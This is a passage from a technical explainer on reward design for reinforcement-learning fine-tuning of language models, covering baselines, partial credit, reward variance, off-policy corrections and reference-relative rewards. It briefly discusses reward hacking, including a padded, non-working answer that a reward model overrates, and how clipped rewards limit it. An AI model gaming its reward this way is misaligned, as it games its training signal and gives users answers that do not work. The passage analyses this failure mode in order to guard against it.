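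The researchers tested the measure by training four small language models with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences. They used 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination, and another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the simulated ground truth. The table gives the rise in ground-truth reward if a developer had picked the reward model with the highest accuracy of either kind:

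| Policy | Highest ordinary accuracy | Highest harm-aware accuracy | Best of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.187 | 2.187 | 2.257 |

Choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy identified the best one for both Llama policies, did worse than choosing by ordinary accuracy for OLMo, and made no difference for Qwen. Across all 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the rise in ground-truth reward, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much worse than accuracy on the training prompts.

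One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much these measures miss. It was the best of the 13 for OLMo, raising the ground-truth reward by 0.281, but it lowered the reward by 1.945 for the smaller Llama model and by 0.969 for Qwen. After training with it, the smaller Llama model won only 0.9% of comparisons with its untrained version. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 0.850, in the middle of the range, which did not indicate that training would go so badly.

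### Half marks or all or nothing

When a program can check an answer, developers decide how much partial credit to give. Shang and colleagues tested this choice with IFBench, a set of precise, program-checkable instructions. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. In one dataset, for example, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using two different rewards. One gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave one point only for following both.

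If the model was already much better at one instruction than the other, a reward that gave half marks could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. The researchers saw the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, so it isn't limited to one model. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at first, both rewards tended to work.

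But with the all-or-nothing reward, the model in the Qwen setting learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the others. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because calculations on graphics processors aren't perfectly repeatable.

This happens because an all-or-nothing reward is informative only when the policy succeeds. The Qwen runs sampled a group of 96 answers for each prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of following both instructions, 38% of the groups contain no successes. If the chance is 0.1%, 91% contain none. The policy learns nothing from such a group because all the answers score the same. Whether it learns anything in training can therefore depend on a few lucky successes early on.

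Half marks can still work when one instruction is much harder than the other. In two further experiments, Qwen3-1.7B started out much better at one instruction but learned both quickly with half marks. The all-or-nothing reward worked in one of these experiments and failed in the other. It often failed when the model initially had almost no chance of following both instructions. The starting probabilities can therefore help identify a risk of failure, but they aren't enough to tell which reward is better.

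Several other papers support partial credit when full success is rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the common view that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing successes more frequent. In one experiment, the reward was based on the number of single-character edits between the model's attempt and a target string. In another, a reward model scored the steps of a reasoning problem. With these graded rewards, the model combined partial reasoning steps into valid solutions that differed from its training examples. The paper attributes earlier failures to sparse all-or-nothing rewards.

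*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit according to how closely their code resembles the code in successful attempts from the same group. Because the failures that earn the most credit resemble successes, the policy may be less likely to get stuck producing them. But if the whole group fails, there is no successful code to compare with, so the method gives no partial credit and can't help a policy find its first success.

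Another approach is to give partial credit early in training and then remove it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming tasks that a policy almost never solves. One policy earned credit for each test passed during its first 100 training steps, and after that only for passing all of them. It improved faster and more steadily than a policy trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The second policy improved slowly and sometimes got worse again, even when it had a small chance of success at the beginning. *ExpRL* (2026) also starts with partial credit, scoring progress against a reference solution before switching to a reward for the final result. It relies on a model often being able to recognise progress towards a given solution more easily than it can produce the solution itself.

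The order matters because all-or-nothing rewards can fail at the start, when there are no successes to learn from, while partial credit can fail later, when the policy earns it reliably and has little incentive to risk an unfamiliar answer. Shang and colleagues make the same distinction, and recommend all-or-nothing rewards only if the policy has some chance of a fully correct answer. None of these experiments establishes a general rule for when to switch.

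### Reward models that rank well but teach slowly

A policy can also learn slowly without being drawn to a mediocre answer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over answers drawn from the policy.

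When rewards have low variance, advantages and updates are small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for a general language model but assumes exact updates and tiny steps.

Ranking accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving them all nearly the same score. The researchers prove that, for a simpler policy with a separate logit for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good answer a high score and every other answer a much lower one.

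To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, with RLOO. They used five reward models trained on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing the scores of the simulated ground-truth reward without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale so that larger numbers alone couldn't give a reward model higher variance.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
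|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on answers from other models | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Ground-truth reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground-truth reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even did better than the ground-truth reward. After one pass, the rise in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

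These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, and accuracy looks bad partly because one of them was deliberately squeezed. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the trained reward models, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. The algorithm also matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should undo much of the squeezing, and RLOO does not.

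The two results seem to conflict. In the running example, the original scores have a variance of 1.48. Lowering the partial answer's score to −1.0 reduces the variance to 0.43, which should slow learning, yet the policy reaches the complete answer much sooner. Shang and colleagues point out the same pattern in their theorem, where the true rewards start with the higher variance.

This happens because variance changes as the policy learns. With the original scores, the policy soon gives mostly partial answers, and the variance drops to about 0.05 by the time the complete answer is at its rarest. Razin and colleagues describe how slowly a policy learns when its answers all score about the same. Shang and colleagues describe how a policy can reach that state even if it starts with plenty of variance.

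The total variance also doesn't show which answers the reward separates. In the running example, most of the variance comes from the distance between the bad answer and the other two. Lowering the bad answer's score would raise the variance, but it would also increase the partial answer's advantage and make the policy more likely to get stuck on it. Widening the gap between the partial and complete answers does more to help the policy move to the complete one.

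## Does subtracting a baseline change what the model learns?

The partial answer in the running example becomes more common partly because its score of 1.5 is above the policy's average of 0.65. Raising the baseline to 1.9 doesn't change the average update, as long as the policy learns from its own fresh answers. This holds even though only the complete answer then has a positive advantage, and each partial answer the policy writes lowers its own probability. A baseline affects the outcome through noise, or when another part of training breaks the conditions behind this result.

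### Why the average update stays the same

Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof and credit the result to Williams, whose 1992 paper introduced the plain policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. Subtracting b from the reward adds −b · ∇log π(y) to the update for answer y. Averaged over the policy's answers, the size of this extra term is

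Σ π(y) · b · ∇log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇(Σ π(y)) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the fact that ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one whatever the policy's weights are. The proof requires that the baseline b not depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from, and that the answers come from the current policy. The baseline can still depend on the prompt, the policy's weights or other sampled answers.

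The table shows how this works for the partial answer's logit in the running example. Each entry is the average contribution from one kind of sampled answer, weighted by how often the policy writes that kind.

| Answer sampled | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.65 | Baseline 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.060 | −0.041 | −0.003 |
| Partial | 0.360 | 0.204 | −0.096 |
| Bad | 0.210 | 0.347 | 0.609 |
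| Total | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

With a baseline of 1.9, sampling a partial answer lowers its logit. But bad answers now have an advantage of −2.9, so sampling one lowers its probability and raises that of the alternatives, mostly the common partial answer. These two changes cancel exactly on average, so no choice of baseline stops the average update from favoring mediocre answers.

The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because subtracting b from every score lowers the objective by b for every policy.

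### How a baseline changes the noise

Training estimates the average update from a few sampled answers, and the baseline affects how much these estimates vary. Write s(y) for ∇log π(y) and g for the average update. The variance of an update from one answer is then

average of (r(y) − b)² · ‖s(y)‖² − ‖g‖².

Only the first term depends on b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the baseline with the least variance:

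b* = average of r(y) · ‖s(y)‖² / average of ‖s(y)‖².

This is a weighted mean of the scores, with more weight on answers that change the policy more when sampled. In the running example, b* is 0.23 and gives a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.34 for no baseline, 0.40 for the ordinary mean and 1.74 for a baseline of 1.9. With a baseline of 1.9, training would need more than four times as many samples as with the ordinary mean to get equally precise updates.

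The mean does slightly worse than no baseline here only because the scores are near zero. A reward model trained on pairs could just as well give scores that are all 10 higher, and the variance without a baseline would then rise to about 54. The mean is a safe choice because it would also rise by 10, which would keep the variance at 0.40.

The average reward isn't generally the best baseline, though. Weaver and Tao prove that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward in the limit where later rewards count as much as immediate ones. When later rewards counted for much less in their small test system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward. Their theorem also concerns tasks in which each action affects later rewards, and there are no later rewards when a whole answer is scored once.

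For that case, they get the same result as Dayan (1990) for a choice between two outputs. Dayan's baseline weights each output's reward by the probability of the other output. Suppose a policy chooses the right output 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.1, but the best baseline is 0.9. A right output then has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. Either sample raises the right output's logit by 0.09, so sampling adds no noise to the update. Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that a high baseline can sometimes steady training on a hard prompt.

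### Small groups and the standard deviation

GRPO's baseline slightly violates the first condition, because the group mean includes the score of the answer being judged. In a group of G answers, this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction. With eight answers, the average update is 12.5% smaller, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate. RLOO avoids this reduction by leaving the answer's own score out of the baseline.

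When the baseline is the group mean, a group of equally scored answers has no effect on the policy. A fixed baseline would still produce an update, for example by lowering the probability of every answer in a failed group. On average, this helps only to the extent that the policy has some chance of succeeding. If it has none, these updates average to zero and only add noise.

Ignoring these groups also makes individual advantages look biased. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group. All eight fail in 43% of groups. In the rest, the success rate averages 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and correct answers get too little credit. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the baseline is too low in the remaining groups, and correct answers get too much credit.

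One correction, HA-DW (Yang et al., 2026), enlarges positive advantages on problems that are hard relative to a reference level that changes during training, and shrinks them on easy ones. But with a plain group mean, the ignored groups would have contributed nothing to the update anyway, so leaving them out doesn't bias the average update. HA-DW is better understood as a way to give hard problems more weight.

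Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares methods by how much weight each gives to successes and failures. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, subtracting the mean gives successes and failures each a weight of p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation changes this to the square root of p(1 − p). A problem the policy solves 1% of the time then counts 20% as much as one it solves half the time, compared with 4% without the division.

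When scores take more than two values, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the direction of the average update on a single prompt. This is clearest in a group of two answers, where the advantages have the same size however far apart the scores are, so the policy learns only which answer scored higher. In the running example, this reduces the influence of the large gap between partial and bad answers, and the complete answer becomes slightly more likely from the start instead of less likely. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly varies from group to group, so dividing by it has little effect on the direction of the average update.

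Dividing by the group's standard deviation also helps once the policy writes mostly partial answers. In a group with one complete and seven partial answers, the half-point gap between complete and partial answers equals 3.0 standard deviations. In a group with one complete, four partial and three bad answers, it equals only 0.39. But the division also enlarges meaningless gaps. If a reward model scores eight equally good answers between 1.50 and 1.51, GRPO makes those differences count as much as real ones.

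### Answers from an older policy

Generating answers is expensive, so developers often use a batch for several updates, or let separate machines write answers while training continues. The answers then come from an older policy, which we can call μ. Researchers call this off-policy training, and it breaks the second condition of the proof. The baseline's average contribution is now

−b · Σ μ(y) · ∇log π(y) = b · ∇KL(μ ‖ π).

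A positive baseline therefore pushes the policy away from the older one, and a negative baseline pulls it closer. The term is zero only when the two policies are the same. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives this as part of a larger formula.

Suppose the policy in the running example has moved to 5% complete, 80% partial and 15% bad answers, but training still uses answers from the starting policy. Fresh answers would raise the partial answer's logit at a speed of 0.28. The old ones raise it at 0.38 with no baseline, 0.51 with a baseline of 0.65 and 0.76 with a baseline of 1.9. The higher baseline, which seemed likely to discourage partial answers, now makes them spread faster. This happens because the old data contains more bad answers than the policy now produces, so lowering the probability of the answers in that data favours the partial answers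 that have replaced them.

Training a model to make failed answers less likely can also ruin the policy. In ordinary training, the model samples new answers as it learns, so a failed answer that becomes rare is seldom sampled and training lowers its probability less. An old batch contains the same failures on every pass, and training can lower their logits without limit. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With plain REINFORCE, the model did well at first but later produced mostly unusable text.

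A sufficiently low baseline prevents this, but only by making every advantage positive or zero, which discards the information in wrong answers. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) uses that information. It gives correct answers full weight and multiplies the update from a wrong answer by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. A wrong answer that has become a tenth as likely therefore counts a tenth as much. TOPR kept improving on GSM8K while PPO made little progress, and it also beat DPO.

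With TOPR the baseline mainly sets the balance between successes and failures. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, a baseline of c weights them by 1 − c and 1 + c. When a share p of the training answers is correct, successes supply an effective share of

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c).

Using the mean reward as the baseline always gives correct answers 50% of the total weight in training. Le Roux and colleagues found the highest accuracy when this share was about 10% to 20%, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. If half the training answers are correct, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, the mean is 0 and the best baseline is about 0.6 to 0.8. The evidence comes from Llama models on maths, but it contradicts the usual assumption that the mean is the natural choice.

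In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues present AsymRE, a method that calculates the advantage by subtracting an adjustable baseline V from the reward r. They explain that lowering V emphasises high-scoring answers, while raising it penalises low-scoring ones more. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) writes this baseline as the mean reward minus a constant, and shows that subtracting the constant makes the policy imitate the older policy's answers, both good and bad.

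Decugis and colleagues write AsymRE's baseline as the mean plus a constant and class the method as biased towards failures. A positive constant would raise the baseline above the mean, whereas the other papers describe AsymRE as lowering it. The results that Decugis and colleagues report for failure-biased training therefore shouldn't count against the version in the other papers.

Advice to lower the baseline and advice to raise it can both be right, because methods weight old failures differently. AsymRE gives them full weight, so training is safer with a lower baseline, which puts more weight on successes. TOPR reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so it can safely use a higher baseline and learn more from failures.

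*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven maths benchmarks in an off-policy setting. AsymRE averaged 48.4% accuracy and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 70.2% for GRPO, but did worse than GRPO on three sets of competition problems.

#### What theory says about old data

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find only two ways to guarantee that training on old answers leaves the best policy in place once the model has reached it.

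One way to correct exactly for the difference between the policies is to multiply each answer's update by π(y)/μ(y). But this ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 145, so a few answers can dominate an update.

The other way is to subtract the KL penalty from each answer's score before taking the group mean. In the running example with β = 1, the best policy gives 12% complete, 84% partial and 4% bad answers. At that point, the penalised score

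r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π0(y))

is 1.16 for all three answers. Any sample of old answers then has a mean of 1.16, every advantage is zero, and training stays where it is. This works because the penalty makes up for the differences in score exactly, whichever policy wrote the answers.

The guarantee holds only if the penalty is part of the score. GRPO normally keeps the penalty as a separate term, and many reasoning runs leave it out. Without a penalty, the best policy in the example writes only complete answers. Old partial and bad answers still have non-zero advantages, so training on them keeps changing the policy even after it has reached that optimum.

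Cao and colleagues also explain why lowering the baseline can help. A policy trained on old answers may overrate kinds of answers that are rare in the data. With the plain group mean as the baseline, their guarantee holds only if the data cover everything any candidate policy might write. Subtracting a further constant from the baseline keeps the policy near the data, and the data then only have to cover what a good policy would write, one that the trained policy should match. In their theorem, the constant is proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts, so its effect fades as the data grow.

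These results are purely theoretical and assume that training finds the exact minimum of its loss. They also concern a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty, while Arnal and colleagues mainly studied one without it.

### Does the group mean reward failure?

Suppose a policy produces four wrong answers that score −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. Their mean is −0.85, and subtracting it gives the last two answers advantages of +0.05 and +0.15, so training appears to encourage them even though they are wrong.

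Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, regard this as a basic flaw in GRPO. In one early batch from their own training, 18% of the answers had failed and still received a positive advantage. Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, never lets the baseline fall below a correctness threshold:

b = max(threshold, group mean).

With a threshold of 0, the four wrong answers keep their negative scores as advantages. Once the group mean rises above 0, the method works like GRPO and compares correct answers with one another.

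The researchers tested CoRPO on a judging task. Qwen3-8B was given a question with one right and one wrong answer and rated both on a four-level scale. Its reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the right answer higher, depending on the margin, and −1 or −2 otherwise. The researchers trained separate models on coding and maths questions, then tested each on both subjects.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Right at least once in 16 tries, GRPO | Right at least once in 16 tries, CoRPO |
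|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did worse in the field it trained on and better in the other one. The differences are small, and the test sets have only 196 coding and 157 maths questions. The gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is about two questions, and Garg and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Success in at least one of 16 tries is also a weak measure of judgement, because random ratings would almost certainly rank the answers correctly at least once. The score mostly reflects how often a model makes the same mistake on all 16 tries.

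#### Where a gain could come from

A fixed threshold would leave the average update unchanged, as the proof shows. CoRPO's baseline isn't quite fixed, because the group mean includes the answer's own score, but with eight answers per group this has the same effect on the average update as shrinking each gap between scores by at most an eighth. Wrong answers with a positive advantage therefore can't explain a large difference in the average update.

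For example, if the policy only ever writes the four wrong answers, each with a probability of 25%, the best of them gains the same amount of probability under either baseline. With a baseline of 0, training pushes all four down, but it pushes the other three harder, so the best one still gains. If −0.7 is too high a score for a wrong answer, a higher baseline doesn't correct the error.

The two baselines can still have different effects within a single group. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, each with a probability of 20% under the policy, and the correct answer, which also has a probability of 20%, wasn't sampled. The group mean leaves the correct answer's logit unchanged, while the threshold raises it by 0.17 by pushing down the four sampled answers. In groups that do contain the correct answer, the threshold gives it less credit than the group mean would, and over many groups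 the two effects balance.

In a run of limited length, a model trained to strongly favour whatever answers it happens to sample may settle on a few familiar ones before it finds better ones. Garg and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which Mei and colleagues conclude that baselines mainly control how aggressively a policy commits to sampled answers, and that reducing variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the best policy.

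Reused data can't explain the CoRPO results, because training made only one update on each batch of fresh answers. PPO-style clipping also has no effect in this setup, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers. Sampling noise remains a possible cause. Dividing by the standard deviation could also matter, but the paper omits that step from its formulas.

Another possible cause is that the researchers discarded every group in which all the answers had the same reward. This doesn't matter with the group mean, because such groups contribute nothing to the update. With a threshold, though, a group of all wrong answers would have made those answers less likely, so discarding it removes part of the average update.

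We can calculate how much of the full average update each method keeps in a simpler case, with rewards of 1 and −1, a threshold of 0 and eight answers per group. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, CoRPO keeps about 76% and GRPO keeps 87.5%. At a success rate of 1%, CoRPO keeps only about 53%, while GRPO still keeps 87.5%. CoRPO therefore gives less weight to the hardest problems than GRPO does.

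Halfway through training on coding questions, a model trained with CoRPO solved 75.6% of the hard ones in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the gap had almost closed, with CoRPO at 80.9% and GRPO at 81.7%. Garg and colleagues see the delay as a kind of curriculum, in which the policy learns to solve easier problems first. If so, the filter may be responsible for part of that curriculum.

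The researchers also argue that GRPO overestimates advantages because the group mean falls below the true mean about half the time. But this is true of any unbiased estimate with symmetrical errors, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. The argument therefore again depends on noise having lasting effects. In a run with only four answers per group, where the mean is noisier, CoRPO overtook GRPO on the unfamiliar field within 100 steps. The noise explanation predicts this result, but one comparison isn't enough to settle the question.

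A better test would compare the two methods with groups of increasing size, keeping every group and leaving each answer's own score out of its baseline. If CoRPO's advantage comes from noise, it should shrink as the groups grow.

Giving failures extra weight isn't always good for generalisation either. Decugis and colleagues trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on programming problems, varying the balance between successes and failures. Emphasising failures led to fast early progress, but the reward later declined, the answers became less varied and plain GRPO caught up. Generalisation to competition maths also suffered. Emphasising successes made the policy settle quickly on a narrow set of answers.

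They advise keeping the two sides balanced early in training and emphasising failures only later. CoRPO does roughly the opposite. About 70% of its samples used the threshold early on, but only about 20% at the end. That may protect it from the late decline that Decugis and colleagues saw, but nobody has shown that its early emphasis on failures is what helps on unfamiliar tasks.

### Training on deliberately bad samples

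The complaint about rewarding failure is much stronger when developers go looking for bad answers. As a policy improves, it writes its worst answers so rarely that ordinary training almost never gets to push them down. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find them. It aims to draw answers with probability proportional to

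π(y) · exp(−β · r(y)),

where β sets how strongly the sampling favours low scores. (It isn't the weight of the KL penalty.)

Subtracting the sample mean would be a mistake here because it can make bad answers more likely when other answers in the sample are worse. Suppose half the samples are backup instructions that don't work, with a score of −1, and the other half are instructions that erase the phone, with a score of −3. The mean is −2, so the useless instructions have an advantage of +1 and training makes them more likely. The current policy's answers would offset this on average, but they aren't in the sample.

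Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, avoids this by lowering the probability of every answer the second model supplies, whatever its score. It also makes an ordinary policy-gradient update on the policy's own answers, which protects average quality.

The experiments used models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, with answers limited to 20 and 100 tokens. At the same average reward, including the KL penalty, RePULSe produced fewer very bad answers than standard methods, at least where such answers were already rare. It updated the policy half as many times, because the second model used the rest of the sampling budget. The gain depended on training until the policy had nearly stopped improving. With weaker KL penalties, where learning takes longer, standard methods given the full number of updates did much better than RePULSe.

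The researchers counted an answer as very bad if the training reward model scored it below −5 in one setting or −7 in the other. They chose these cutoffs by reading examples, and most answers below them were terrible. But both the search and the count would miss a harmful answer that the reward model scored at +1.

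## What changes when a model is rewarded for beating a reference answer?

Subtracting the score of a reference answer, a particular answer to the same prompt, leaves the average update unchanged, like any other baseline. If we write

d = r(answer) − r(reference),

then training on d gives the same advantages as training on the raw score. To change what the policy learns on average, developers have to bend the difference, so that a point gained above the reference counts for more or less than a point gained below it.

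Subtracting the reference's score from the answer's gives a difference, d, in which the arbitrary offset C(x) cancels. This makes the sigmoid meaningful when applied to d, whereas the offset would distort the result for a raw score. A positive d always means that the reward model prefers the answer to the reference, and σ(d) is the probability of that preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Four rewards from one difference

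Suppose the reference answer to the phone question is itself a partial answer, with a score of 1.5. The differences are then 0.5 for a complete answer, 0 for a partial one and −2.5 for a bad one. The table shows four rewards that developers could build from them:

| Reward | Complete | Partial | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.50 | 0 | −2.50 |
| max(0, d) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| σ(d) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
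| log σ(d) | −0.47 | −0.69 | −2.58 |

Using the simple softmax policy from before, we can calculate how fast each answer's probability changes at the start of training:

| Reward | Complete | Partial | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | −0.0020 | +0.242 | −0.240 |
| max(0, d) | +0.0017 | −0.0025 | +0.0007 |
| σ(d) | −0.0002 | +0.041 | −0.041 |
| log σ(d) | −0.0020 | +0.183 | −0.181 |

The signs of the rewards matter more than their sizes, because a higher learning rate can make up for smaller rewards. Only max(0, d) makes the complete answer more common from the start. It removes the partial answer's reward advantage over the bad answer, which had drawn the policy towards partial answers. At the same learning rate, complete answers reach 50% in less than half the time they take with the raw score.

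However, the policy no longer learns to avoid bad answers, because partial and bad answers both get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.025. The policy writes partial answers more often, so their logit falls faster and bad answers become slightly more likely.

With σ(d) and log σ(d), the complete answer still loses ground at first, but the two differ in how hard it is to leave the partial answer later. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the partial answer, complete answers must be sufficiently more common than bad ones before they start to catch up. Under Mei and Osband's condition, the required ratio is 2.5 for d, 1.7 for σ(d) and 4.3 for log σ(d). The log-sigmoid makes the partial answer hardest to leave because it shrinks the gap between complete and partial answers by more than half, from 0.5 to 0.22, but shrinks the gap between partial and bad answers only from 2.5 to 1.9.

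### Flattening the top or the bottom

Both sigmoid rewards flatten out above the reference, which also limits how much the policy can gain from answers the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy finds a padded answer that doesn't work but that the reward model scores at 5.5. Under d or max(0, d), this answer earns 3.5 more than the complete one, compared with 0.36 more under σ(d) and 0.46 more under log σ(d). No matter how high its score, such an answer can't earn more than 1 under σ(d) or more than 0 under log σ(d).

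The exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty shows both effects. The first three columns give the best policy for β = 0.1 when the padded answer doesn't exist. If it does exist, the reward multiplies its odds relative to the complete answer by the factor in the last column.

| Reward | Complete | Partial | Bad | Padded against complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 93% | 7% | 0% | × 10¹⁵ |
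| max(0, d) | 89% | 7% | 4% | × 10¹⁵ |
| σ(d) | 22% | 77% | 1% | × 36 |
| log σ(d) | 43% | 57% | 0% | × 96 |

Flattening the reward for high-scoring answers guards against reward hacking, but it also weakens the incentive to move from a passable answer to an excellent one. Giving zero reward to every answer that scores below the reference guards against the model learning to produce mediocre answers. However, it doesn't correct for overrated answers at the top, and it removes the difference in reward between passable and bad answers.

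A smaller β can restore some of the lost incentive. With σ(d), a β of about 0.024 brings complete answers back to 93%. It also raises the padded answer's odds by a factor of about 2 million. That is far less than with the raw difference, but the policy would still be vulnerable to hacking.

### When no answer beats the reference

The policy learns from the reward max(0, d) only when an answer beats the reference. Complete answers make up 5% of what the policy writes, so 66% of groups of eight contain none and have no effect on the policy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses groups of five, for which the share is 77%. If the reference were a complete answer with a score of 2.0, none of the three kinds of answer would beat it, and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt. The other three rewards would still distinguish all three kinds of answer.

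Some training methods discard groups of answers that provide no training signal. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, so that every batch contributes to the update. This filtering saves computation, but it can't help a policy that never beats the reference.

Real scores also vary within each kind of answer. Suppose partial answers score 1.5 on average and complete answers 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the partial answers then beat the reference, and their average reward as a group rises from 0 to 0.20. In the same calculation as before, complete answers still become more common from the start, but only half as fast, and partial answers become more common too. If the variation comes from the reward model's errors, max(0, d) rewards the partial answers that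 the reward model overrates.

A floor below the reference avoids some of these problems. With max(−1, d), the three answers earn 0.5, 0 and −1, so the reward still separates partial answers from bad ones. The complete answer's probability rises from the start, though at a rate of only 0.0002. *LongR* (2026) tested a floor of −1 on a different reward, which was for reasoning over long documents and had an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. The floor raised the average score on LongBench v2, a test of long-document reasoning, from 36.2 to 37.0. The gain is small, but it suggests that very low scores can lose some detail without harm.

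Developers can also set negative differences to zero, using max(0, ·), and add the result to another reward as a bonus. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a correct solution earns extra reward if a second measure, alignment, is above its mean. Otherwise, it gets only the ordinary reward for being correct. The bonus therefore never lowers a correct solution's reward, and correct solutions still score higher than incorrect ones.

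### Contrastive rewards

Most published methods flatten the reward at high scores. An early exception is *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts a reference score and leaves the difference unchanged. Before training, Shen, Zhang and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned starting model and score them with the reward model. During PPO training, the reward for each new answer is its own score minus the average of the stored scores for that prompt.

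The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 compared the answers, and people decided cases where it gave a tie or contradicted itself. The lead over ordinary PPO, measured as wins minus losses, was 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 points on summaries and 6.1 points on a separate safety dataset. For helpfulness, the paper gives 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another. The 23-point entry repeats the wins, ties and losses from a different comparison, so it may be a copying error. Most of these tests used about 100 prompts, so a difference of ten points could be due to chance.

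Subtracting the reference answer's reward can't produce these gains through the average update. To explain them, Shen and colleagues offer a theorem that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the average difference between an answer's reward and the reference's shrinks as the reward model's error rates grow, so prompts on which the reward model is unreliable count for less. But the raw reward already has this property. If the reward model wrongly passes a fraction c₀ of bad answers and wrongly fails a fraction c₁ of good ones, good answers earn 1 − c₀ − c₁ more than bad ones on average, with or without a reference.

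The theorem also fails in a simple case. Suppose the reward model is perfect and 80% of the starting model's answers are good. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so the average difference must be zero, but the formula gives 0.19. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the answer and the reference are equally likely to get the same reward whether the answer is good or bad. Here they get the same reward 80% of the time when the answer is good and 20% of the time when it is bad.

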